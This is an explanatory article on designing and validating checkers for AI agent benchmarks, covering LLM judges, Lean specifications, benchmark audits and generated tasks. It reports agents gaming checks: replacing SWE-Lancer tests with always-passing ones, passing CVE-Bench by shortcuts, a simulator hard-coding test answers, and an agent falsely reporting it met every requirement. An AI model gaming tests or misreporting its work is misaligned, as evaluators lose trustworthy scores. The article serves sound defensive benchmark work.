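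Dente and colleagues measured how such rules affect coding agents. In 80 tasks, agents had to build the server for a blogging site from scratch. The site's required behaviour was always the same, with 19 operations such as creating an article or deleting a comment. The tasks used eight web frameworks, which are libraries for building web applications, and had up to three additional rules:

- The code must have four layers in separate folders, and each layer may use only the layers below it.
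- The program must use a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- It must access the database through a particular library that represents records as objects, instead of writing queries directly.

The same tests sent 32 requests to each server and made 291 checks on the responses. Three separate programs inspected the code. One looked for the four layers and examined every import, a statement that lets one file use another. The other two searched for signs of the required database and library. A server that broke any rule scored zero, however well it worked.

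The table shows five of the ten pairings of agent program and model. A run succeeded fully only if it passed all 291 checks and followed every rule.

| Agent program and model | Checks passed: no extra rules | Checks passed: all three rules | Full success: no extra rules | Full success: all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
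| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% |

Among the eight pairings that passed more than half the checks without extra rules, the average fell by 30 percentage points when all three rules applied. The fall was still 28 points when Dente and colleagues ignored the structural rules and scored only the programs' behaviour, so almost all of the loss came from programs that worked less well when the agent had to follow the rules. Agents rarely wrote working programs with the wrong structure.

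The causes of failure support this. Dente and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the failed runs of two models. A broken rule was the main cause in about 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures and in none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28. About 71% of each model's failures were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved incorrectly. Database errors were especially common, and the rule requiring a database lowered scores the most. PostgreSQL reduced the average score by 19.3 points and SQLite by 14.3, compared with 9.1 for the four layers. The effect of the database library was too small to distinguish from zero.

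Agents might break structural rules more often in ordinary work, because the instructions in this study described how the benchmark would assess the programs, including their structure. The architecture check was also fairly shallow. It would pass a program that had the right folders and imports even if much of the code was in the wrong layer.

The study covers a narrow range of tasks because every server implements the same site. This makes the comparison between rules fairer, but the effect could be larger or smaller for other programs. The models it used are also no longer the strongest available.

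### Proving the wrong theorem

Unlike sample tests, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In the proof language Lean, a programmer can state and prove a theorem about a function. Lean's check guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that it describes what the user wanted.

One true theorem of this kind about the faulty "largest number" function is that no number in the list is larger than the result. For the list −5, −2, the function returns 0, and neither number is larger than 0. Lean would accept a proof of this theorem even though the function is wrong. A full specification also has to state that the result is in the list, and nobody could prove that for this function.

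Stanford's *VeriBench* tests whether agents can state the right theorems. In each of its 884 tasks, an agent translates a Python program into Lean and adds tests, a specification and theorems. One example is a function that adds two numbers. An agent might state that the order of the numbers makes no difference, but that would also be true of a function that multiplied them. The theorem that matters is that the result equals a + b.

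Leaving out a theorem can be more serious in security software. Another example is a function that copies data into a fixed-size space and must refuse data that are too long. The important theorem is that whenever the copy succeeds, the data fitted. Stanford points out that a version that never refuses can pass all the unit tests while violating this theorem. If the agent leaves the theorem out, nothing in the file will reveal the problem.

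A Lean file can also compile without proving its theorems, because Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. A benchmark therefore has to search for these placeholders as well as run Lean.

| Agent and model | Files that compile | Theorems without a placeholder | Coverage of the reference theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
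| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 20.6% | 4.3% | 0.156 |

Theorem coverage, unlike the test coverage in DVBench, measures how much of a reference specification the agent's theorems express. Every file from Codex and Claude Code compiled, but their theorems covered only about a tenth of the reference specifications. Gemini had the best coverage of the three, although most of its files did not compile.

A language model estimated the coverage, and its scores are only a rough guide. *VeriBench* (2026), a preprint on the benchmark, reports that they had a correlation of 0.52 with the judgements of five people, or 0.70 after statistical adjustment. The correlation between rankings was only about 0.32, so small differences between agents mean little. But the gap between 100% and about 10% is much too large for errors in the scores to explain easily.

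The reference files may also have problems. Stanford describes the theorems in them as fully proved but reports a remaining placeholder rate of about 0.57. If some proofs are unfinished, the theorems could still be true, but there would be less assurance that they are.

Feedback from Lean does not seem to solve the problem. The ICML conference version of *VeriBench* reports that agents improved their overall scores by 14.3% when they could correct their work repeatedly, yet theorem coverage stayed at or below 0.11. This is to be expected, because Lean reports errors in a proof but cannot report that an important theorem is missing.

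*VERINA*, a set of 189 coding tasks in Lean, scores the code and the specification separately. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 52.3%. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so current agents may well do better. A benchmark can avoid part of the problem by supplying the theorem and asking the agent only for the code and the proof, but its designers then have to make sure they have stated the right theorem.

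## Using a language model to judge what rules cannot

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a report for investors from a set of Word documents. A program can check that the report exists, opens in Word and has a section on risk, but there is no fixed rule for judging whether it is well organised. Other requirements are clearly either met or not, but it is hard to write a program that checks them.

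| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The report is a Word file in the right folder | A program |
| It gives the size of a trading lot as 2,500 shares | A program, if someone has written a test for that figure |
| Every figure matches the source documents | A person or language model that reads both |
| It is well organised | A person or language model, and two careful readers may disagree |

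Benchmarks usually start with a program that applies the fixed rules, because these checks take very little computing power and always give the same result. A language model, called the judge, then marks the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. LEGO-Eval, the checker for generated rooms, is a judge that can also look up data about the room.

### Rules and a judge on the same work

In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 200 tasks they reconstructed from users' sessions on DuMate, an agent platform. Most tasks ask for things like documents, slides, images or code.

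The fixed rules consist of 1,257 pass-or-fail checks, about six per task. Of these, 482 test whether the output exists, 459 whether it has the required content and 228 whether its format is valid. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gives a score from 0 to 4 on each of 2,308 criteria. A language model drafted the checks and rubrics, and people reviewed them. Niu and colleagues fixed the rubrics before they scored any agent's work, so they could not adjust the criteria to suit a particular result.

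The rules and the judge check some of the same things. About 34% of the judge's criteria cover whether the work includes everything required, and only 12% cover readability. A missing file fails the rule that checks whether it exists and also gets zero from the judge. The two scores should therefore agree to some extent no matter how good the judge is.

Niu and colleagues tested five agent programs with each of four models. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including how many tokens (words or parts of words) the agents wrote.

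| Agent program | Checks passed | Judge's score | Output per task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 87.2% | 77.2% | 9,079 |
| DuMate | 86.3% | 82.3% | 36,219 |
| Hermes | 85.2% | 81.0% | 29,407 |
| Claude Code | 83.7% | 79.2% | 24,527 |
| OpenClaw | 80.9% | 78.0% | 20,051 |

OpenCode passed the most checks but got the lowest score from the judge. The judge's score counts for 70% of the final score, so OpenCode came fourth overall. It wrote less than half as much as any other agent, so its files may have had the required content and little else. But the judge may also give longer work higher scores regardless of quality. Human marks for the same files would help to settle this, but Niu and colleagues report none. They report only averages, which do not show how many tasks passed every check and still got a poor mark.

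With the other three models, the rules and the judge ranked the agents almost identically. The order was the same for GLM-5.2, and only two neighbouring agents swapped places for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Opus 4.8.

Two of DuMate's failures show what rules and language model judges can each catch. In one task, DuMate made all 20 slides but spent its remaining time on tiny layout checks and never exported them. A rule that checks whether the file exists would catch this. In another, its report for investors gave 2,000 shares per trading lot instead of 2,500. A judge with the source documents could catch this without a test for that figure, though it might miss the mistake.

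### How accurately models judge constraints

In *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of how accurately eight language models judge whether a plan meets a constraint. They collected 405 constraints on meal plans, daily schedules and workouts, such as a daily limit on calories. People labelled whether a particular plan satisfied each constraint, and about 60% of the labels were "satisfied". GPT-4o's verdicts matched the labels 97.0% of the time. The next best model, Llama-3-70b, matched 90.6%, and the worst matched 68.2%.

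Madmoni and colleagues conclude that every model except GPT-4o judged satisfied constraints much more accurately than violated ones. They suggest that claims in a plan, such as an opening line stating that it provides 2,000 calories a day, may have misled the models. But they compared F1 scores, which tend to be higher for whichever label is more common. Their figures imply the following shares of correct verdicts, which show no consistent bias.

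| Model | Satisfied constraints | Violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 83% |
| Llama-3-70b | 90% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8b | 77% | 86% |

Even GPT-4o falsely accepted about nine of the 164 violated constraints.

Those plans were all under 2,000 tokens long. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on research reports that averaged 7,100 tokens and coding-agent logs that averaged 49,400. Each of their 2,458 test cases paired one piece of work with one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and on violated ones, so random guessing scores 50%.

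| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, before they resolved disagreements | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as people. By the same measure, GPT-4o would have scored about 97% on the 2024 constraints. The newer test requires judges to find evidence in much longer work, so this comparison does not show that judges have got worse. Peng and colleagues removed the 6% or so of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may do worse on a rubric that still contains such criteria.

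The judges made two main kinds of error. Some accepted partial evidence and so passed work that should have failed. In one case, a hidden instruction told an agent to keep secret keys private and not to mention the instruction. The agent refused to reveal a key but told the user about the instruction. The judge still decided that the agent had met the criterion against disclosing hidden instructions, because the agent had refused to reveal the key.

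Other judges added requirements that were not in the criterion, which leads to false rejections. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated a conditional requirement as mandatory even when its condition had not been met.

### Whether a run tested the constraint at all

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) judge such conditions by asking two separate questions. They studied the packaged guidance in SkillsBench, which includes an instruction to use Excel formulas for any calculated values in a spreadsheet. The judge first decides whether the agent added any calculated values. If not, the constraint is "not covered", and the run gives no evidence either way. If so, the judge decides whether the agent used formulas (a pass) or typed in results from elsewhere (a fail).

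A judge asked only whether the agent broke the rule would pass every run that had no calculated value, just as an empty plan satisfies a van's load limit. This would happen often, because the runs covered only 39% to 46% of the constraints on average, depending on the agent and model.

Tan and colleagues tested their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on a sample of 359 constraints, each paired with a run.

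| Question | Judge agreed with people | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the constraint covered? | 318 (88.58%) | 352 (98.05%) |
| Was it not covered, a pass or a fail? | 294 (81.89%) | 343 (95.54%) |

The 88.58% score does not measure how well the judge can tell whether an agent met a constraint. It counts passes and fails as the same answer, so a judge that reversed every pass and fail could still score 88.58%.

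The difference between the two rows reflects 24 cases in which the judge and the people agreed that the constraint was covered but disagreed about whether the agent had met it. Tan and colleagues do not report how many constraints in the sample were covered. In the runs the sample came from, the judge counted about 44% as covered. If the same share applied to the sample, the judge counted about 157 of its 359 constraints as covered, and it disagreed with the people on at least 15% of the constraints that both considered covered.

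### A language model before the rules

Some benchmarks that score only with fixed rules still rely on a language model to read the work. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores travel plans with code to make the scoring accurate and consistent. But the agents write their plans in ordinary language, so another model, Qwen-Plus, first converts each plan into structured data. The conversion can introduce errors or repair them, as in these invented examples.

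| Agent's plan | Converted plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train arrives at 18:39, dinner at 19:00 | Train arrives at 19:39, dinner at 19:00 | A good plan fails the timing check |
| Two nights, with a hotel for the first only | The same hotel on both nights | An incomplete plan passes the hotel check |

The converter may even be instructed to edit the text it converts. In *TravelPlanner* (2024), it is prompted to replace vague entries, such as eating on the road, with a dash.

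In DeepPlanning, a travel plan is fully correct only if it passes every check, so one conversion error is enough to fail it. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, produced fully correct plans 35% of the time, and it is unknown how many of the failures came from the conversion. The benchmark's shopping tasks avoid this problem because the agent fills a shopping cart in a fixed data format, which a program compares with the correct cart.

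Benchmark designers can test a converter by comparing its output with conversions by human experts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports such a test of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which replaced the more expensive GPT-4o as the converter for TravelPlanner. DeepSeek matched the experts' conversions at least as well as GPT-4o did, but the paper gives no figures.

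Checking only that data has a valid format can miss errors in its contents. In *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024), a model converted travel requests into JSON, a common format for structured data. The software allowed the model to write only valid JSON, yet 8% of the results had at least one wrong entry.

Models can also make mistakes when they translate the rules. One constraint in *U-Define* (2026) was that the cook must get a snack during cooking. The model's version required only a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after the meal would pass.

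### Requiring a fixed format

A benchmark can avoid using a model to convert agents' work by requiring them to submit it in a fixed format. For example, Google's *NATURAL PLAN* (2024) gives models worked examples to copy, then uses fixed text patterns to find the dates and places in their answers. No model can change the plan before the check, but a good plan with a different layout will fail.

These failures can outweigh everything else a benchmark measures. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a simple parser that could read only three of 20 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. The model often put its JSON inside other formatting, gave its numbers in plain text or ran out of space before it finished. A more tolerant parser read all 20. With the first parser, the model could not have scored more than 15%, however good its answers were.

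A strict format is fair if another program, such as a warehouse system, has to parse the work. It is harder to justify for an itinerary that a traveller will read. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* also warns that requiring JSON could interfere with an agent's reasoning. A benchmark that requires a strict format should report unreadable submissions separately from bad plans, because the two problems need different remedies.

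### How to validate a judge

The first step is to collect examples of good and bad work, including bad work that looks good. Madmoni and colleagues edited some of their plans to control whether the plans satisfied a constraint. At least two people should label each example independently, then settle any disagreements by looking at the work again. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of people agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, and the labelling took about 500 hours. If people often disagree about a criterion, it needs rewriting before a judge can use it.

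The designers should then compare the judge's verdicts with the labels separately for each type of constraint, because an overall average can hide a serious weakness. They should also count false acceptances and false rejections separately. On coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use. Reading the judge's explanations also helps, since a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *FinReasoning* (2026), experts check whether each explanation follows the rubric and reflects what the answer contains.

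Small changes to the prompt can have large effects on a judge's score. Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding logs by 11.8 percentage points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's score on these logs, often by ten points or more. These tests used only a fifth of the data, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. After validating a judge, designers should keep the model, the prompt and the number of criteria per request fixed, and repeat the validation if any of them changes.

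Finally, the designers should run the judge several times on the same work. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three to five runs improved accuracy, but that further runs added little. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but repetition cannot correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

Agreement between different models is also weak evidence of accuracy. *OmniaBench* (2026) reports that five model judges gave the same verdict on 86.3% of 9,808 criteria, but warns that they may share biases. Comparing their verdicts with human labels could reveal mistakes that all five make.

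## Building the checker and testing it before use

A checker can contain mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an agent that gave only empty replies. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent that used GPT-4o passed 35%.

### How an agent passed by doing nothing

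τ-bench compares the airline's database at the end of a conversation with the database that the task's author expected. Most tasks require a change, such as a new booking. But in 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database as it was, so both pass.

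Another agent, which replied by listing the whole database, scored 40%. It passed the same 19 tasks because it changed nothing, and one more in which the checker only searched the reply for a particular piece of text.

It is better to keep the impossible tasks than to delete them, because a useful agent has to know when to change nothing. ETH SRI Lab, a computer science group in Zurich, asked coding agents to fix 235 bugs that someone had already fixed, and counted any meaningful change to the code as a failure. An agent that did nothing would have scored 100%. No model scored significantly above 50%, and most scored below 30%.

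TREK avoids rewarding inactivity by reporting its impossible trips separately and requiring the right reason for each refusal, which an empty reply cannot give.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on how designers report their results.

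A benchmark has task validity if agents can succeed at a task exactly when they have the ability the designers want to measure. Shortcuts and impossible tasks violate this. A benchmark has outcome validity if the checker passes the work exactly when the agent has succeeded at the task. False acceptances and false rejections violate this.

The boundary between task validity and outcome validity is not always clear. In their paper, Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, but on their website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they score τ-bench 100% for task validity and 50% for outcome validity.

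They applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could replace the test files with a test that always passes | Up to 100% without solving a task |
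| KernelBench | Random tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignored irrelevant extra text, and a language model judge accepted some empty replies | Up to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

Seven of the ten benchmarks had a fault in task validity, and seven had one in outcome validity. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, eight did not disclose known problems. The counts do not show how serious the faults were, because a benchmark was counted if it missed a single item. MLE-bench, for example, is one of the seven with a fault in task validity, although it scored 90% on that part.

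Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent has to make the website's database pause. The checker looked for a pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without running, so agents could pass by adding it anywhere. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently that the researchers became suspicious and found that an agent could pass by contacting the server itself.

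### Repairs since the audit

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* repository includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench and another that repairs the 13 broken OSWorld tasks. For SWE-Lancer, the lab recommends putting the password-protected archive of tests inside a second one, which also hides the names of the test files. The lab offers ways to reproduce the faults in KernelBench and WebArena but no repairs.

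τ-bench needed much more than one patch. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton offers a cleaned version with the other 26. *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version of both the airline and retail tasks, called τ-Bench Verified. In March 2026 Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, included community fixes in τ³-Bench. Its code repository, *tau2-bench*, counts more than 75 of them.

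### Four parts that describe different tasks

Many of these faults arise because people often write a task's instruction, environment, reference solution and checker separately. Each part can look reasonable alone but contradict another, as in these examples from τ-bench.

| Fault | Parts that disagree |
|---|---|
| The customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several cards on file | Instruction and environment |
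| The answer key cancels a flight that the policy forbids cancelling | Reference solution and policy |
| The answer key contains the wrong passenger details | Reference solution and instruction |
| The task refers to dates that have passed, so the agent cannot do what the customer asks | Instruction and environment |

The first two examples lead to false rejections. An agent fails if it charges a different card from the one the author had in mind, even though it followed the instruction. An agent that obeys the cancellation policy also fails, because the answer key violates the policy.

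Rana and Ivanov call this problem artifact drift, where "artifact" means any of the four parts of a task, not the work that the agent produces. Later checks and audits can find individual contradictions, but only those that someone thinks to look for. Their method, Anchor, instead generates all four parts from a single set of rules. They used it to build ERP-Bench, the benchmark of purchasing and manufacturing tasks.

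### From an expert's rules to a finished task

The method starts by asking someone who knows the work to describe it. Rana and Ivanov hired ten freelancers with at least five years' experience of business management software. In about 20 hours of interviews, the freelancers described the customers, suppliers and products involved, the decisions an employee has to make, the rules, and what the business wants to minimise or maximise.

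An engineer then writes the rules as a constraint program, a form of optimisation model. Take the task in which an agent has to supply 32 office panels from a stock of 27 and a choice of four offers. A simplified program would be

minimise Σ pᵢqᵢ
subject to
27 + Σ qᵢ ≥ 32
qᵢ = 0 or qᵢ ≥ mᵢ
qᵢ = 0 if offer i arrives after the deadline
profit margin on the panels bought ≥ 28.7%

where qᵢ is the number of panels bought from offer i, pᵢ is the price of each panel and mᵢ is the offer's minimum order.

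Next, the software picks figures at random from set ranges, such as prices, stock levels and deadlines, and gives the program to a solver called CP-SAT. If the solver finds a solution and proves that none is better, the task goes ahead. For the panels, the certified solution is to buy 11 from the fourth offer for $3,065.92.

Four generators then write the parts of the task.

| Part | What the generator writes for the panels |
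|---|---|
| Instruction | A request in ordinary language to supply the 32 panels at the lowest cost |
| Environment | A database with 27 panels in stock, the customers' orders and the four offers |
| Reference solution | A purchase order for 11 panels from the fourth offer |
| Checker | Tests of the deadlines, minimum orders and margin, and of whether spending equals $3,065.92 |

Suppose the designers change the fourth offer's minimum order from 11 panels to eight. The best order is now eight panels for $2,229.76, and regenerating the task updates every part. If people had written the parts by hand, someone could easily have changed the offer in the database and forgotten to update the answer key. The checker would then have failed an agent that found the cheaper order.

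The checker tests only the rules and the total, so an agent's purchases can differ from those in the reference solution. If two suppliers offer the same price and delivery time, for example, the agent can use either.

The software generated 300 tasks in about 11 minutes from 29 patterns of work. The experts had spent about 40 hours in all, half on interviews and half on reviewing early tasks. That total excludes the engineers' time, which was probably much longer. Rana and Ivanov report that an earlier benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks.

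The software also discarded 732 sets of figures as infeasible. For 457 of them, the solver had only run out of time, so some may have had a solution that was hard to find. ERP-Bench may therefore lack some of the hardest problems that its rules allow.

### What one source cannot fix

If the original rules are wrong, Anchor copies the mistake into every part. For example, if the expert forgets to mention that the firm has stopped buying from the fourth supplier, all four parts will treat the order as correct.

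The generators can also turn a correct rule into an unclear instruction, and the business software may have default settings that affect the result but that the program doesn't account for. A second expert who works through the finished tasks is more likely to notice these problems than another automated check. They are at least easy to fix, because correcting the program or a generator corrects every task that depends on it.

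Anchor also suits only work that leaves its results in a database and has rules an engineer can write as constraints. Rana and Ivanov exclude negotiation, persuasion, and decisions that depend on a manager's unwritten judgement.

### Five tests for a checker

Designers can find many of the checker's faults by testing it on work whose right verdict they already know. The table uses the four parcels of 6, 5, 4 and 3 kg and the van that carries 10 kg.

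| Test | Example | Right result | What a wrong result exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit nothing | An empty plan | Zero | The checker counts missing work as success, or the starting state already passes |
| Submit the reference solution | {6, 4}, {5, 3} | Full marks | The task is impossible or its parts disagree |
| Submit different valid solutions | {6, 3}, {5, 4} | Full marks | The checker accepts only its author's solution |
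| Submit work with planted defects | {6, 5}, {4, 3} | Fail | A check is missing or too lenient |
| Look for results that beat the certified optimum | An accepted plan with one trip | None | The checker omits a rule that the solver obeyed, or miscalculates the result |

The do-nothing agent scored zero and the reference solution received full marks on all 300 ERP-Bench tasks. None of the 16,159 trials met every constraint and beat the certified optimum. Rana and Ivanov also had a language model check the parts of each task for contradictions, but they do not report how many it found.

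These results are good evidence that the parts agree, but weaker evidence that the checker catches mistakes. The reference solution, the certified optimum and the checker all came from the same program, so comparing them cannot reveal a rule that the program omits. Also, only the roughly 3,900 trials that met every constraint could have beaten the optimum. Planting defects, such as an order that arrives one day late, would have tested the individual checks more directly.

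An exhaustive search can certify an optimum without a constraint solver. *DetourBench* (2026), which measures how efficiently agents find information, calculates the smallest possible number of steps by searching every route through each task. A successful run with fewer steps would reveal a fault. The designers also remove each step of the shortest route and search again to check whether the task requires it. In four tasks, they change a fact in the source material and confirm that the correct decision changes too.

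### EngiWorld's easy defects

In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested their checkers on alternative and defective work as well as reference solutions. Their benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs, such as designing a mechanical part or laying out a circuit board. Experts decided what counts as success, and AI turned their criteria into checkers that reopen the agent's files and measure them.

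| Work submitted | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, chosen at random | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Solutions that used a different simulation program | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Different designs for a lightweight part | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Empty submissions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Reports that stated results without supplying the files | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The people who wrote the tasks labelled the alternative and defective work before running the checker, and a second person reviewed the labels without seeing the verdicts. Seeing the verdicts first could have tempted them to accept a surprising one as correct.

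The perfect results are less impressive because all 96 reference solutions passed only "after review and repair". Gao and colleagues do not report how many failed at first, which would have given some idea of how often a new checker is wrong.

The defective work was also very easy to reject. Any checker that tries to open the required file will fail a submission without one. The 42 rejections do not show whether the checkers would notice a hole drilled 1 mm from the right place. Gao and colleagues required every checker to reject flawed work before its task entered the benchmark, but they give figures only for these two simple kinds of flawed work.

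Agents' real mistakes would make better test cases. In one EngiWorld run, an agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. In another, it gave a mounting hole the wrong role and reported that it had met every requirement. The checkers caught both. Designers could collect errors like these and make smaller versions of them to find the smallest error the checker can detect.

### When the checker is wrong and the model gets the blame

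In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the faults they found in their own checkers. Their benchmark, ReviveBench, has ten tasks in which an agent repairs broken scientific software, such as a 2019 molecular viewer that no longer works with current versions of Python. In 13 other tasks, the agent writes a new engineering or business program from a specification.

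They found 28 defects in the checkers and related material. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. They had first thought the model was at fault in 27 of the 28 cases.

The record does not show that checkers usually err on the strict side. Researchers have a reason to investigate a failed run, but a wrongly accepted run looks like a success, so they may never re-examine it. The record also counts defects rather than affected runs, so it does not show how much the scores were wrong.

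One clue that a reference might be wrong was that several models gave the same "wrong" answer. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which had multiplied the figures by a factor that the specification never mentioned. In another task, three models produced identical logs, with events one cycle earlier than in the reference. The reference program contradicted a worked example in the specification. Testing the checker on the reference solution could not have revealed this error, because the same program had produced the expected answers. Liu and colleagues recommend adding a few test cases with answers worked out by hand.

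Agreement between models on an answer that differs from the reference is only a reason to investigate. In one case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The software that produced the reference had repaired a self-crossing outline before measuring its area, and the grading software had not.

Tasks that no model can solve deserve the same attention. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line, repaired 28 tasks. Models then solved several that none had solved before, and no unsolved tasks remained. In EngiWorld, all seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks they attempted. Most of these may be hard, but it would be worth testing whether some of the checkers reject good work.

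Designers can catch some of these problems before release by reading the logs of trial runs. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which covers healthcare tasks, tries each task on several agents first and redesigns it if an agent finds a shortcut or if more than one answer is reasonable.

### Choosing tolerances

A checker that compares measurements has to allow some error, and its designers have to choose how much. Suppose a task tells the agent to estimate the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by cutting it into ten strips with straight tops. The exact area is 1/3. The method gives 0.335, which is 0.5% too high. If the checker allows an error of only 0.1%, it will reject every agent that follows the instruction correctly. If the designers' reference solution uses the exact formula, it will pass, and they won't notice the problem.

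To check that each tolerance is achievable, Liu and colleagues solve every case with the method in the specification and measure the error. The first time, they found four tolerances that the required methods could not meet. They also deleted one case because they could not show that its tolerance was achievable.

A tolerance can also be too generous. Three of their criteria required a program to succeed on at least 90% of cases, so a program that converted 12 of 13 circuit designs correctly received full marks even though the checker had proved that the remaining circuit was wrong. A margin of error makes much more sense for a measured temperature or distance than for something that is either right or wrong. In ReviveBench's accounting tasks, a difference of one cent is a failure. EngiWorld allows errors of 0.005 to 0.08 mm in the shape of some parts but requires electrical connections to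 match exactly.

### Checking the work, not the agent's figures

The more serious false acceptance in ReviveBench was in a task to write a fluid-flow simulator. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. One 134-line submission had no grid and instead used exact formulas for the test flows, which the specification included. It also reported zero for the divergence, a measure of whether fluid is appearing or disappearing where it should not, and the checker accepted that value without verifying it. The submission passed every check after Liu and colleagues renamed one of its outputs without changing its calculations.

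They recommend recalculating such figures from the submitted work, as ConstraintBench does with costs. Recalculating might not have been enough here, because the exact formulas may describe a flow whose divergence is close to zero. The checker probably also needs test flows for which the specification gives no formula. The three strongest models wrote real simulations, but their scores are not evidence of this, and Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the scores were.

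### Hiding the tests without hiding the rules

An agent that can read the tests can write a program that passes them and does nothing else. If it can change the tests, as in SWE-Lancer, it can pass without writing such a program. Hiding a file may not be enough. An earlier audit of KernelBench found that correct answers remained in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. It is safer to keep the checker and its data outside the agent's environment until the agent has finished.

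The instruction must still state every rule the checker applies. ReviveBench's agents received a specification and three worked examples but could not see the test data or the pass marks. This was fair in principle, but no agent could have guessed the missing factor in the accounting task. Designers should hide the test cases but disclose the rules, units and file formats.

Hidden tests are also less useful if a model saw the solution during training, a concern raised in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. To study this, Liu and colleagues deleted part of a program and asked agents to rebuild it. Some of the new code closely resembled the original, scoring between 0.51 and 0.96 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When they changed all the names in the program and removed references to the paper behind it, the similarity fell to between 0.03 and 0.44, but no model's pass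 rate fell. The models therefore did more than copy remembered code, though they may have remembered the method.

### Versions and regrading

A repaired checker can change old scores. Whether the designers also have to run the agents again depends on what they changed.

| Change | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|
| The checker is corrected but the agents' task stays the same | Grade the saved work again |
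| The specification gives agents new information | Run the agents again |
| The environment, data or tools change | Run the agents again |

Liu and colleagues follow the first two rules. An agent that failed because of an unclear specification might have succeeded with a clear one, but regrading its old work cannot show whether it would have. Where regrading is possible, it saves a lot of money. Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $18.78 per task on EngiWorld, so running it again on the 306 tasks would cost about $5,700. To regrade work, the designers need to keep everything the checker uses, including the files and the final state of the database.

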